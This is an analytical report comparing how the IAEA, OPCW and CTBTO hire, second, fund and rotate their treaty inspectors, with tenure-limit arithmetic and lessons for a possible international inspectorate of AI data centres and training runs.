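# Secondment or direct hiring: how international verification bodies staff their inspections, and what would suit AI inspectors

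## Who employs an inspector, and why it matters

An international verification body checks whether states are keeping a treaty, usually by sending inspectors to the places the treaty covers. Inspectors need uncommon technical knowledge, and most experts who have it already work for a government, a national laboratory or a company. A verification body can hire these experts, borrow them from their employers, or train them and call them up when it needs them. Whoever set up an international inspectorate for artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same choice. Its inspectors would visit data centres and examine training runs, the computations that produce AI models, which often use thousands of chips for weeks or months. No such inspectorate exists, and most of the practical experience of staffing inspections comes from three older bodies.

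The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It calls this work safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, according to a tutorial from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors have monitored the destruction of member states' declared stockpiles, and they visit industrial plants that handle chemicals a weapons programme could use.

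The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO* describes its three parts: a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, a data centre that analyses their signals, and a division that prepares on-site inspections. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine had not done so by November 2024. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission runs the system with a provisional secretariat, and "CTBTO" usually means that commission. No state can request an inspection before the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO's inspectors have worked only in exercises. We can learn from its experience how inspectors are prepared, but little about how they act when a real government has something to hide.

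### Five questions behind the labels

A direct hire is someone the organisation selects, appoints and pays from its own budget, under its own staff rules. The IAEA's "regular staff" are direct hires in this sense. The agency recruited them through its standard process, pays them from its regular budget and employs them on fixed-term contracts of at least a year. IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) lists 1,136 of them in the professional grades on 1 June 2025, across the whole agency and not only among its inspectors.

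In a secondment, a government or another employer lends one of its employees to the organisation for a time, and the employee keeps the right to return.

A cost-free expert works at an international organisation but is paid for wholly or mostly by a donor state. Only some cost-free experts join the organisation's staff. The term overlaps with secondment but does not mean the same thing. An expert whose ministry is holding a job open is on loan, but one who resigned from a laboratory to take the same post is not.

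Consultants are non-staff who work in a personal capacity on a defined task for a limited time. The IAEA had 280 of them on its regular budget in June 2025. A roster is a list of trained experts who keep their ordinary jobs and whom the organisation can call up for an inspection. The CTBTO is training people for such a list, which states will have to accept under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

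Even insiders use these labels loosely. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SSTS Policy Series*, the American programme that recruits experts for the IAEA describes cost-free experts in general as employees of the agency, with the rights of regular staff. But according to the IAEA's *Cost-free experts*, only one of the three types comes under the staff rules; the other two work under individual service agreements. A label alone therefore doesn't show how far a government can influence an inspector. That depends on five separate questions: who selects the person, who pays, who may give instructions, who decides on renewal, and where the person works afterwards.

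| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who may instruct | Who decides on renewal | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The organisation | The organisation | The head of the organisation | The organisation | Wherever the person finds a post |
| Secondment | The lender offers, the organisation accepts | Either, depending on the loan agreement | The organisation, if the agreement is clear on the point | Both | Back with the lender |
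| Cost-free expert on the staff (IAEA) | The donor state proposes, the IAEA chooses | The donor state, through the IAEA's payroll | The Director General | The IAEA, with the donor's agreement | Open, unless the expert is also on loan |
| Cost-free expert outside the staff (IAEA) | The donor finds the expert, the IAEA accepts | The donor, wholly or partly | Depends on the service agreement | In effect both, since the donor pays | Open, unless the expert is also on loan |
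| Consultant | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, within the agreed task | The organisation | Other clients or employers |
| Roster inspector (CTBTO, after entry into force) | States propose, the secretariat designates, states may refuse | The ordinary employer, between inspections | The organisation, during an inspection | The secretariat and the states, through the list | The same job as before |

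On paper, a cost-free expert who joins the IAEA's staff is hard to tell from a direct hire. The Director General appoints both, the same staff rules bind both, and neither may take orders from a government. But the donor state proposes the candidates for the expert's job, funds the salary and must agree to any extension. The expert knows that the state can let the job lapse, even though it has no right to give instructions.

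Who pays a person can determine whether they may be on the staff at all. CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules for the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023) bars the head of the secretariat from approving any payment from a government to a staff member, so an official who draws a salary from a home ministry cannot be on the staff. Under the IAEA's arrangement for cost-free experts on its staff, the donor state sends the money to the agency, and the agency pays the expert. Paying through the agency makes a real legal difference but changes the expert's incentives less, because the post still depends on the donor's willingness to fund it.

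Governments also keep some influence over inspectors who are hired directly. The CTBTO appoints all its staff for fixed terms, normally of up to three years, with no right to renewal. Both the CTBTO and the OPCW limit most professional staff to seven years in total. An inspector who must leave will need another employer, and for a specialist in nuclear explosions or nerve agents, the most likely one may well be their home government. The prospect of working for an outside employer can therefore affect an inspector's thinking long before the job starts.

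### The duty to take no instructions

The organisations' main legal answer to this is the international civil servant, an official who answers to the organisation as a whole and not to their own state. The model is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. Its first paragraph forbids staff to "seek or receive instructions" from a government or from anyone else outside the organisation. Because the rule covers seeking instructions as well as receiving them, an official who asks the ministry at home for guidance breaks it even if the ministry never replies. In the second paragraph, member states undertake to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff.

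All three verification bodies have the same pair of duties in their founding texts, but the wording differs on whom it protects and binds.

Article VII of the IAEA Statute bars "the Director General and the staff" from taking instructions from "any source external to the Agency", which would include a company as well as a government. It also bars them from disclosing industrial secrets. That paragraph does not mention inspectors separately. Its plain terms do not cover a consultant, or a cost-free expert outside the staff, so any equivalent promise has to come from the person's contract. This is presumably one reason the IAEA requires a cost-free expert who needs confidential safeguards information to join the staff.

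Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention refers to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". The word "other" means that inspectors count as staff, and the same article places the Inspectorate inside the OPCW's secretariat. People who inspect for the OPCW are therefore its employees.

The test-ban treaty, by contrast, allows for inspectors who are not staff. Article II, in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), lists the inspectors and inspection assistants alongside "the members of the staff", rather than "the other members of the staff". The duty to obey only the organization therefore also covers people outside the secretariat, and the Director-General takes responsibility for what an inspection team does. New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* likewise defines an inspector as an individual whom the secretariat has designated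 to carry out an inspection, without mentioning who employs that individual. A geophysicist from a national laboratory could therefore owe the CTBTO undivided obedience during an inspection and return to the laboratory when it ends.

The no-instructions duty is backed by penalties for staff but not for states. Staff swear to it when they join, in an oath that has hardly changed between the IAEA's early staff regulations and the CTBTO's current ones, and an organisation can discipline or dismiss an official who breaks it. The paragraphs that forbid states to influence the staff attach no penalty to doing so. The duty also ends when the official leaves. CTBTO staff must keep the organisation's confidences for life, but nothing prevents a former official from immediately taking orders from a government. The duty therefore settles only one of the five questions, who may instruct, and does so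 in almost the same way for a direct hire and for a cost-free expert on the staff. It does not affect pay, renewal or later employment.

### The hiring standard

All three founding texts also make securing the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in choosing staff. The IAEA Statute specifies technical competence, and the test-ban treaty adds professional expertise and experience. The texts then require due regard for recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". At the IAEA, geography and member states' contributions to the agency both count, but explicitly subject to merit. The OPCW and the CTBTO may take inspectors only from citizens of states that have joined their treaties.

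Recruiting staff from many countries is partly a way to share out desirable jobs. It also affects whether states believe an inspectorate's findings, because a government is more likely to dismiss them if the staff comes mainly from its rivals. The IAEA's staff is still unevenly spread. In June 2025, nationals of 108 of its 180 member states held regular professional posts, and Western Europe supplied a third of the staff.

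Arrangements in which a donor pays are hard to reconcile with this standard. The IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy it advertised between mid-2023 and mid-2025. For a cost-free post on the staff, by contrast, the donor state runs its own search and puts forward at least three candidates, according to the IAEA's guidance to governments, *Cost-Free Experts* (2019). The agency still interviews them and can turn them down, and a donor with a large nuclear industry may well find three excellent people. But the agency is choosing from a list that one government drew up, and its cost-free experts will tend to come from the states that pay for them.

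### Four effects to judge by

How good each of these arrangements is depends on how it affects inspectors' loyalty and impartiality, how up to date their skills are, and how much knowledge is lost.

Loyalty concerns whose orders a person follows, while impartiality concerns whether the person's findings are fair and whether others can see that they are. People often confuse the two, but an inspector can have either without the other. An inspector who spent twenty years in one country's reactor industry may be loyal but partial, giving its operators the benefit of every doubt without any ministry asking for it. Another might commit a serious breach of loyalty by passing copies of inspection notes to an intelligence service at home, even though the findings are fair and every measurement in the official report is correct.

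The no-instructions duty deals directly with loyalty, but impartiality is harder to secure through rules. The CTBTO's rules don't require staff to give up their national sentiments or their political and religious convictions, only to show reserve and tact about them, which seems realistic about what an organisation can ask. Inspectors' appearance of impartiality matters as well as their conduct, because a sound finding does limited good if the inspected state can persuade others to ignore it on the grounds that a hostile government paid the inspector's salary.

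Skills currency is how closely an expert's technical knowledge matches current practice in the field under inspection. It tends to decline once the expert leaves a laboratory or plant for an international secretariat, and declines faster where the technology changes faster. Secondment and rosters are attractive here because the expert comes straight from current work and goes back to it.

Knowledge loss occurs when experienced people leave and take with them what they know about inspecting, particular sites and past cases. Much of this institutional knowledge is unwritten, such as which operator's records usually contain mistakes or what a normal day at a given plant looks like. Long service protects this knowledge but also lets technical skills go out of date, and an organisation that refreshes its skills by replacing its people loses institutional knowledge.

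Governments have favoured staff turnover from the start. The IAEA Statute calls for a minimum of permanent staff, and CTBTO managers must bear in mind the "non-career nature" of their organisation when making appointments. Budgets can have a similar effect. Between June 2023 and June 2025, 249 people left the IAEA's regular professional staff and only 175 joined, partly because a shortage of money had delayed recruitment.

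## The IAEA: staff inspectors, and experts paid for by states

The IAEA hires its own safeguards inspectors and pays them from its regular budget. All member states contribute to that budget, so no single government pays the people who visit nuclear sites and check the records. The agency also lets individual states pay for some of the specialists who support the inspectors, such as satellite-image analysts and software developers. But the inspectors' posts depend on a regular budget that has recently left many of the agency's positions empty, and some of the supporting specialists depend on a few donors' willingness to pay.

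Inspectors make up less than a third of the agency's Department of Safeguards. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), the department had around 870 staff from nearly 100 countries, of whom about 275 regularly went on inspections. The others analyse samples, satellite images and states' declarations, or look after equipment and computer systems. More than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards. In 2021 the inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field, about 52 days each, so they spend most of the working year away from the sites.

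### From advertisement to first inspection

In April 2025 the IAEA advertised for new inspectors at P3, a middle professional grade. The vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), required a degree in a subject such as physics, engineering or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. Candidates also needed at least five years of relevant experience, "preferably in the nuclear field", and had to show that they could write analytical reports in English. Experience in nuclear facilities or in verification was only desirable. The agency was looking for professionals who already understood the nuclear fuel cycle and whom it could train as inspectors.

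The IAEA trains new inspectors in a six-month course, which the 2025 recruits were to take from March to August 2026, with no absences allowed. The agency began looking for these recruits in April 2025, so they would not start work in the field until September 2026, more than sixteen months later. The first contract lasts 36 months. If it begins with the course, a new inspector spends a sixth of it in training.

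After the course, inspectors audit a facility's records, measure nuclear material, take samples and service the agency's cameras and seals. They also take on long-running responsibilities at headquarters, where a facility officer keeps the technical file on a site and a country officer coordinates the agency's evaluation of a state. Inspectors build up much of the agency's institutional knowledge in these roles. They also pass it on in the field, where teams of two to ten inspectors rely on members who have visited the facility before. An inspected state may refuse an individual inspector, as Iran has done, but it has no part in hiring inspectors.

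### A seven-year rule with many exceptions

The IAEA's rotation policy applies to all its professional staff, including inspectors. According to *Professional staff*, the IAEA's guide for applicants, the agency rotates staff so that member states get their nationals back with new expertise and the agency gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge. A first appointment is typically for three years, and the longest tour of service "shall normally be seven years".

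The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, and the agency's staffing figures suggest that it makes many. Of the 1,136 people in regular professional posts on 1 June 2025, the IAEA expected 360 to leave within seven years, because 277 would reach retirement age and 83 already held their final fixed-term contract. If seven years were an absolute limit, all 1,136 would have to leave in that time. Very few would retire from the agency, because only someone hired in their late fifties or later could reach retirement age before the limit. The 277 expected to retire by 2032 make up almost a quarter of the professional staff, so many of them must have been allowed to stay longer than seven years.

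The departure rate points the same way. The 249 departures from regular professional posts between June 2023 and June 2025 come to about 125 a year. The agency had 1,190 such staff at the start of the period and 1,136 at the end, an average of 1,163, so about 11% left each year. A strict seven-year limit would remove at least a seventh of a stable workforce every year, which is about 14%. (The 11% is approximate. The staff shrank by 54, while the agency's counts of arrivals and departures imply a fall of 74.)

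The forecast of 360 departures also probably far understates how many people the agency will have to replace, because it covers only staff whose age or contract already fixes their leaving date. At the pace of the last two years, about 870 people would leave in seven years, including some whom the agency has not yet hired. Retirement would account for a minority of them. Between 2025 and 2027, 78 of the present staff reach retirement age, 30 of them in the Department of Safeguards. Most of the rest will resign or reach the end of a contract, and the agency gets less warning of resignations than of retirements.

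The agency made 175 appointments in the same two years, replacing only seven of every ten people who left. Its vacancies rose as budget limits delayed hiring. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts (15%) were empty, up from 144 two years earlier. These figures cover the whole Secretariat, including specialists in nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, so they don't show how many inspectors left or how many inspector posts were empty. But a hiring delay does more harm in inspection than in most of the agency's work, because each replacement still has to complete six months of training.

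Turnover has been a problem for the Department of Safeguards for at least two decades. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA to correct personnel practices that made it harder to recruit and keep critical safeguards staff. In January 2026 the department was still seeking outside help to preserve "critical institutional knowledge" as staff came and went, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

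### How a state comes to pay for an expert

The agency uses cost-free experts when it lacks a skill or cannot afford to hire someone who has it. It classes them as type A, B or C and negotiates the type with the donor. Type A is the most common in the American programme, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *International Atomic Energy Agency Cost Free Expert (CFE)* (2018).

A type A appointment usually starts when the IAEA writes to potential donor states with a job description and a cost estimate. A state can also start the process by offering to fund an expert for a particular programme, in which case the agency first checks that it needs one. The donor then puts forward three or more candidates, who also apply through the agency's online system. The agency checks that they are eligible, interviews them, and tells the donor whom it has selected and how much that person will cost.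 The donor pledges the money in writing and transfers it. The agency makes the candidate an offer only after the money has arrived.

The donor therefore controls both the shortlist and the money, although the agency sometimes has more say in practice. The American programme noted in its 2004 policy, part of the *SSTS Policy Series*, that the IAEA had in some cases found a suitable person before it finished writing the request.

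Type B is simpler and gives the agency less choice. The donor, which may be an institution instead of a state, identifies one expert and promises in writing to cover the costs. It pays the expert directly, and the agency owes nothing to the donor or the expert. Type C works the same way, except that the agency and the donor share the costs. The agency reserves it for donors in developing countries whose currency is hard to exchange.

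| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | At least three, from the donor state | One, from a donor state or institution | One, from a donor state or institution in a developing country |
| Route of payment | Donor to IAEA, then IAEA to expert | Donor to expert | IAEA and donor share the cost |
| Legal status | Member of the IAEA's staff | Outside the staff, under a special service agreement | Outside the staff, under a special service agreement |
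| First term | One to two years | Up to two years | Up to two years |
| Longest total service | Seven years | Three years | Three years |
| Access to Safeguards Confidential information | Yes, if the work requires it | No | No |

Extending a type A contract depends on the donor's consent, the department's needs and the expert's performance. The seven-year maximum is firmer than the one for regular staff because it isn't qualified by "normally" and covers "any combination of appointments or assignments" with the agency. An inspector who has already served seven years therefore cannot get around the rotation policy by returning as a type A expert at a government's expense.

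The American policy of 2004 is an example of how a donor handles its right to consent. The IAEA had to request an extension of an American expert's contract at least eight months before it ended, so that a committee of US government officials could approve or reject the request at least six months before the end. The committee generally granted one or two years at a time and warned that each further extension was much less likely. It could refuse an extension even if the expert was doing excellent work for the agency.

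### What the two barriers stop

The agency does not allow type A cost-free experts to manage or supervise others, represent the agency, formulate its policy or make its decisions. In the Department of Safeguards, a cost-free expert who needs information classified as Safeguards Confidential must be type A.

The ban on managing and deciding addresses the risk that a donor could buy authority inside the agency. Without it, a rich state could offer to pay for the head of the section that evaluates its rival's nuclear programme when the agency could not afford to fill the post itself. The American programme described a further limit in 2004, under which cost-free experts could join an inspection as technical experts but not as inspectors.

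Experts without authority can still affect a finding. Brookhaven National Laboratory's examples of work by cost-free experts include analysing satellite images, developing statistical methods for evaluating inspection data, writing software for remote monitoring and training inspectors to use measuring instruments. An image analyst chooses which new buildings to point out to colleagues. A statistician helps decide how large a discrepancy in a plant's accounts must be before anyone investigates. A manager with no link to the donor makes the final decision in each case, but can only weigh what the analysts have noticed and reported. The ban protects the agency much better against a donor who wants to overrule its staff than against an expert who, deliberately or not, looks harder at some countries than at others. The agency's best defence against such an expert is to have other people check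 the same material.

The confidentiality rule addresses a different risk, that information about one state's nuclear plants will reach another state or a competing company. States tell the agency how their facilities work and how much material they hold on the condition that it protects those details. The agency derives the rule from INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 and INFCIRC/153, two of its documents that contain the standard terms of its safeguards agreements. The rule covers only staff, so the Director General can give orders to everyone under it and discipline them for a leak.

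This rule does not keep confidential information away from people whom governments pay for. Staff status protects against casual disclosure and against a donor who openly asks for reports, but it offers less protection against an expert who intends to return to a government laboratory and wants to be welcome there.

Neither barrier affects the donor's choice of candidates or its power to stop paying. The donor also monitors the work. Under the 2004 policy, the American programme expected a work plan for each expert at the start and a progress report every quarter. Those reports came from the agency's own support office, a sensible precaution that spared the expert from reporting privately to the government. But the government that received them would also later decide whether the job continued.

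A regular inspector also depends on renewal, usually after three years, but the agency alone decides. A donor could give a cost-free expert similar security by committing money for the full term at the outset and giving up its right to refuse an extension. The present rules do not require this, and a donor with an uncertain budget would have good reason to resist it.

### Support programmes and the experts they send

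Most cost-free experts in safeguards come through Member State Support Programmes, standing arrangements through which states help the Department of Safeguards outside the regular budget. The United States set up the first in 1977. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the agency had little research capacity because its member states believed it should carry out safeguards and leave research to them. There are now 24 programmes, run by the European Commission and 23 states, including China, Russia, the United States and its main allies.

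Under the programmes, the department describes a task and asks one or more donors to take it on, and each donor accepts or declines. A task may be analysing samples, developing an instrument, opening a plant for inspector training or paying for an expert. In 2022 the agency was tracking 410 tasks, of which the United States had accepted 105, the European Commission 35, France 29, the United Kingdom 28 and China three.

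The UK energy department funds the British support programme, and the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL) manages it. According to UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, the programme contributed over £5 million in money and services between April 2021 and March 2024 and paid for three cost-free expert posts. The IAEA's Department of Safeguards made the final selection for all three posts.

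One of the three was a satellite-image analyst who began a two-year term in January 2020. The UK then extended the post by three years, to January 2025. Cost-free posts are meant for temporary needs, but this need was long-standing. When the agency opened its satellite-imagery unit in 2001, the UK supplied an analyst to help start it. Almost twenty years later, the agency again asked for a donor-funded analyst, this time to maintain and expand what the unit could already do. By then, imagery was an ordinary part of safeguards, so the case for paying an analyst from the regular budget was presumably as strong as it would ever be.

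An external communications officer started in March 2023 to handle media outreach and public information and prepare background material for speeches and talking points. The job shows that the ban on representing the agency is narrow, since a cost-free expert may not speak for the Department of Safeguards but may help prepare what its officials say. Donors differ on what they will fund, as the American programme discouraged requests for administrative posts in 2004 because it thought the agency should staff those itself.

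The third expert, a specialist in nuclear material accounting, arrived in February 2024 to link the analysts who use the agency's accounting databases with the developers who build them, and to help make the databases more reliable. No one could easily use such a post to favour a government. It also seems a good fit for donor funding, because it needs a rare mix of skills for a definite project and colleagues can test the results.

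In 2022, according to GAO, cash contributions from all donors paid the salaries of only 35 cost-free experts in safeguards and 24 junior professional officers, who are young staff funded by states, usually for two years. The 35 experts were equal to about 4% of the department's staff. GAO counted people whom the agency paid with donors' cash, so the figure probably leaves out type B experts, whom donors pay directly.

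The United States has long been the largest source of cost-free experts. It sponsored more than 170 between 1977 and 2004, with as many as 28 at once, and in 2004 it aimed to keep 12 to 15 in place. If it still did so in 2022, it would have supplied more than a third of the 35. Brookhaven National Laboratory recruits US citizens for these posts unless it states otherwise, so the experts the United States pays for are generally American. The programmes also benefit the donors' own workforces. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*, written for states thinking of joining, lists among the advantages the skills that a state develops by placing its experts in the Secretariat.

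The same list of advantages includes "No annual commitments". That makes it easier for a state to join but harder for the agency to plan. In 1995, the American programme deliberately cut its number of cost-free experts because its future funding was uncertain and it worried that multi-year posts would take up too much of a shrinking budget. The cut had nothing to do with the agency's need for the experts. Budget problems in donor states are probably a more common danger to the agency than donors that want to influence it.

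The department increasingly relies on donors. In 2022 they gave it $27.4 million in cash, on top of $160.6 million from the regular budget. In January 2026 the department reported that the regular budget still covered inspections, but that improvements to its capabilities were "evermore dependent" on outside contributions. It wanted some donors to promise sustained funding for particular areas, such as training or laboratories. It was also considering a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies for innovation projects.

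## The OPCW: directly hired inspectors who must leave after seven years

Like the IAEA, the OPCW hires its inspectors directly, but it has enforced its seven-year limit much more strictly, and 35 inspectors reached the limit in 2023. Member states have kept the limit but have repeatedly added exceptions since 2014, mostly to keep or rehire experienced people.

### A limit that falls on good inspectors

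OPCW staff work on fixed-term contracts, and their total service may not exceed seven years unless the Conference of the States Parties has specified otherwise. The Conference, in which all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention sit, adopted this limit in July 1999 as part of the OPCW's staff regulations. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy to the Twenty-Eighth Session* (2023), the limit covers nearly all professional staff, apart from those in language services. It does not cover General Service staff, who do clerical and support work. The Director-General may serve at most two four-year terms.

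In its later decisions on the limit, the Conference repeatedly calls the OPCW a "non-career organisation" but doesn't explain why it should be one. One likely argument is that turnover brings a steady supply of fresh knowledge, which the IAEA also expects from rotation. A limit also gives more countries a turn, because a post can go to a different nationality every seven years, while a career official might hold it for thirty. And governments are wary of officials who stay for decades. A section head with twenty years in the job knows far more than a diplomat posted to The Hague for a few years, and a government that distrusts that section head couldn't count on a replacement.

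The main objection to the seven-year limit is that it forces out experienced inspectors, mostly those the OPCW would have liked to keep. Staff are on fixed-term contracts, so the OPCW can already part with a weak inspector by letting the contract run out.

The seven-year limit also makes it harder to keep the right mix of specialists. OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* (2024), a vacancy notice for team leaders, was open to munitions specialists, chemical production technologists, analytical chemists, and health and safety specialists. They cannot easily stand in for one another, since a good analytical chemist may not know how to make an old artillery shell safe. An inspectorate with five munitions specialists would lose one to the limit every 17 months on average, and could lose three at once if it had hired them together. In OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct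 a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General told member states that the limit still made it difficult to balance specialities and also affected training, the transfer of knowledge and succession planning.

### How many people a limit removes

If an inspectorate has N posts, hires the same number of people each year and keeps every inspector for the full limit of T years, its staff consists of T yearly intakes of equal size. One intake reaches the limit each year, so N/T people leave every year. Time served is spread evenly between zero and T years, so the average is T/2.

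The table below applies this to an inspectorate with 100 posts. The last column assumes that each newcomer first takes a six-month course, as new IAEA inspectors do.

| Limit | Inspectors who leave each year | Average time served | Share of service spent on the first course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 1 year | 25% |
| 7 years | 14.3 | 3.5 years | 7% |
| 10 years | 10 | 5 years | 5% |

Two years is the longest first term for a cost-free expert at the IAEA, so the top row shows roughly what would happen if an inspectorate filled every post with short loans. Half the inspectors would be new every year, and a quarter of all inspectors' time would go on the first course. Extending the term from two years to seven removes most of this turnover, but a further extension to ten helps much less, with about four fewer departures a year and an extra year and a half of average experience.

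Multiplying the two results cancels T: (N/T) × (T/2) = N/2. With 100 posts, departures per year times average years served is 50, whatever the limit. An organisation that wants twice the average experience will therefore have half as many departures, and so half as many openings for people with fresher skills or from other countries. States that want more openings disagree with managers who want more experience because the limit determines both.

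Turnover in real inspectorates is higher than the formula predicts, because some people leave early. If inspectors stayed for five years on average, 20 out of 100 would leave each year. A term limit probably encourages early departures. An inspector who receives a good job offer in the sixth year knows that the OPCW cannot promise anything beyond the seventh, and may well take the offer.

### The wave of 2023

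The formula also assumes intakes of equal size, which the OPCW did not have. According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular seven years in 2023, including 21 inspection team leaders, who run a mission and answer for its conduct on the ground.

Inspectors leave in waves because they are hired in waves. If an organisation hires a large group in one year, whether to start a new task or to replace an earlier group, everyone in it who stays to the limit will leave in the same year. For example, an inspectorate of 100 might have hired 40 inspectors in one year and 10 in each of the other six. Over seven years, it would still lose an average of 14.3 people a year. But average service would fall from 4.9 years just before the large group left to 2.1 years once 40 beginners had replaced it. With equal intakes, the yearly changeover would only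 reduce the average from 4 years to 3.

A wave of departures also tends to recur. People who reached the limit in 2023 had joined in about 2016, and if the OPCW replaced them all at once, their successors will reach it together in about 2030. The organisation can make the next wave smaller by spreading its hiring over several years, but it would have to recruit some people before posts fall vacant or leave some posts empty for a while.

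A fixed limit at least makes a wave of departures predictable. The Conference discussed this one a year ahead, in OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), when it expected a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. Normally, the OPCW could have prepared by promoting junior inspectors to lead teams. But it had carried out few inspections from 2020 to 2022 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so too few junior inspectors had gained the experience they needed for promotion.

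Inspectors learn mainly by inspecting, so time served is only a rough measure of their experience. Someone who joined in January 2020 had served three of the seven years by the end of 2022 but might have done very little field work. The OPCW therefore lost experience both when its team leaders reached the limit and when their successors spent part of their seven years at home. In November 2024 the Conference was still concerned that junior inspectors had had fewer chances to reach the best level of operational experience.

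### Ways back in

The OPCW had begun to take back former inspectors long before the wave. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) allowed the Director-General to rehire them for up to three years, but the Conference set conditions. At least a year had to pass between the two contracts, and no other qualified candidate with relevant experience could be available. Rehired people could make up no more than 20% of the inspectors. The Conference said this did not set a precedent for most other staff, and it planned to review the matter in 2017.

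It has renewed the permission four times since then, in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. Officially, rehiring is still an "exceptional and interim measure". But in OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), the Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states, already called it a critical requirement for continuity in the inspectorate. The OPCW has needed rehiring for more than ten years, so it looks more like a correction to a limit that is too short for this kind of work.

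The conditions have also become a little looser. In 2017 the Council recommended replacing the full year's wait with "a break in service" of no stated length. In 2024 the Conference changed the 20% cap to a share of authorised inspector posts, including vacant ones, instead of a share of the inspectors in the Secretariat. This helps most when the OPCW is short of staff. With 100 authorised posts and 15 vacancies, for example, the old wording would have allowed 17 rehired inspectors and the new wording allows 20.

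The job has drawbacks for former inspectors. When the OPCW advertised for rehired team leaders in 2024, it offered a two-year contract with six months' probation and capped total service as a rehired inspector at three years. Applicants needed at least six years' experience as inspectors, so most of their first seven years had to be behind them. They also had to be young enough to serve three more years before the organisation's retirement age. Many such people will have found other work by then, and they would have to give it up for a post they could hold for three years at most.

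Other professional staff could not return in a similar way, and the OPCW had no general power to keep someone whose seven years were nearly over. In September 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama began talks among member states on changing this. They proposed letting the Director-General extend some contracts and rehire some former staff. States agreed on the extensions but not on the rehiring.

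Under the resulting decision, the OPCW (2023) may extend a contract beyond seven years, one year at a time, for up to three years in total. No more than 10 posts may have extensions at once. The Director-General must show that a particular function or project needs continuity, and the staff member must have an excellent record in conduct, performance and passing on knowledge. The last requirement is sensible because it gives staff a reason to share what they know. Without it, an employee might improve their chances of an extension by remaining the only person who understands an important system.

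Rehiring came up again in November 2024, when New Zealand and Mexico had a proposal circulated to the Conference, which left the decision to the Executive Council. In March 2025 the Council agreed that the OPCW could rehire former staff for a second term of up to seven years (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General chooses which posts are open to them, and they compete with other candidates. They should normally have been away for at least three years, though the Director-General can waive this when operations require it. Each person can return under this decision only once, and no more than 20 people may be serving such second terms at any time.

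The Director-General has since described the decision as covering any fixed-term post subject to the limit, which presumably could include inspectors' posts. It is more generous than the rule for inspectors in one respect, because a former staff member who applies for a second full term can be chosen over other qualified applicants, while a former inspector who applies for a three-year post is considered only when no one else is suitable.

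### What the exceptions do to turnover

To extend the formula to these exceptions, suppose that 20 of the 100 posts go to inspectors rehired for three years after serving seven. Each year, 11.4 people (80/7) leave the other 80 posts and 6.7 (20/3) leave the rehire posts, so total departures rise from 14.3 to 18.1 a year. But the rehired inspectors average 8.5 years' experience (the original seven plus half of three), which raises the average for the whole inspectorate from 3.5 years to 4.5.

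The table compares this with two alternatives, in which inspectors who have served seven years hold the same 20 posts on three-year extensions or on second seven-year terms. The actual caps across the whole Secretariat are 10 posts for extensions and 20 for second terms, so the figures illustrate the arrangements rather than the OPCW's actual staffing.

| Who holds 20 of the 100 posts | Departures a year | First-time inspectors hired a year | Average experience |
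|---|---|---|---|
| No special group | 14.3 | 14.3 | 3.5 years |
| Former inspectors rehired for three years | 18.1 | 11.4 | 4.5 years |
| Inspectors kept on for three extra years | 11.4 | 11.4 | 4.5 years |
| Former inspectors rehired for seven years | 14.3 | 11.4 | 4.9 years |

Three-year rehiring increases departures because the same person leaves twice. Most of the extra departures do little damage, since the organisation has a fifth fewer beginners to train. But an extension gives the same average experience with far fewer departures and no gap in which the inspector works for someone else. On these figures alone, keeping good inspectors is better than letting them go and trying to rehire them. The OPCW's member states have nevertheless allowed more rehiring than extensions, probably because an enforced break makes it easier to insist that nobody has a career there.

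A second seven-year term also works better than a three-year one. It gives the highest average experience of the four without adding to departures, and it needs fewer people to come back. To keep 20 posts filled with three-year rehires, the inspectorate would have to recruit 6.7 former inspectors a year. Only 11.4 finish a first term each year, so nearly six in ten would have to return, compared with one in four if the second term were seven years. An inspectorate relying on three-year rehires would probably run out of willing candidates before it reached the 20% cap, except in the few years after a wave of departures like that of 2023, when many inspectors have recently left.

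### Why some states resisted

In the 2023 talks, some delegations feared that rehiring former staff would further disadvantage regions that already had too few people in the Secretariat. They also pointed out that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors, so the most urgent need was met. The Convention's rule on wide geographical recruitment partly supported their position.

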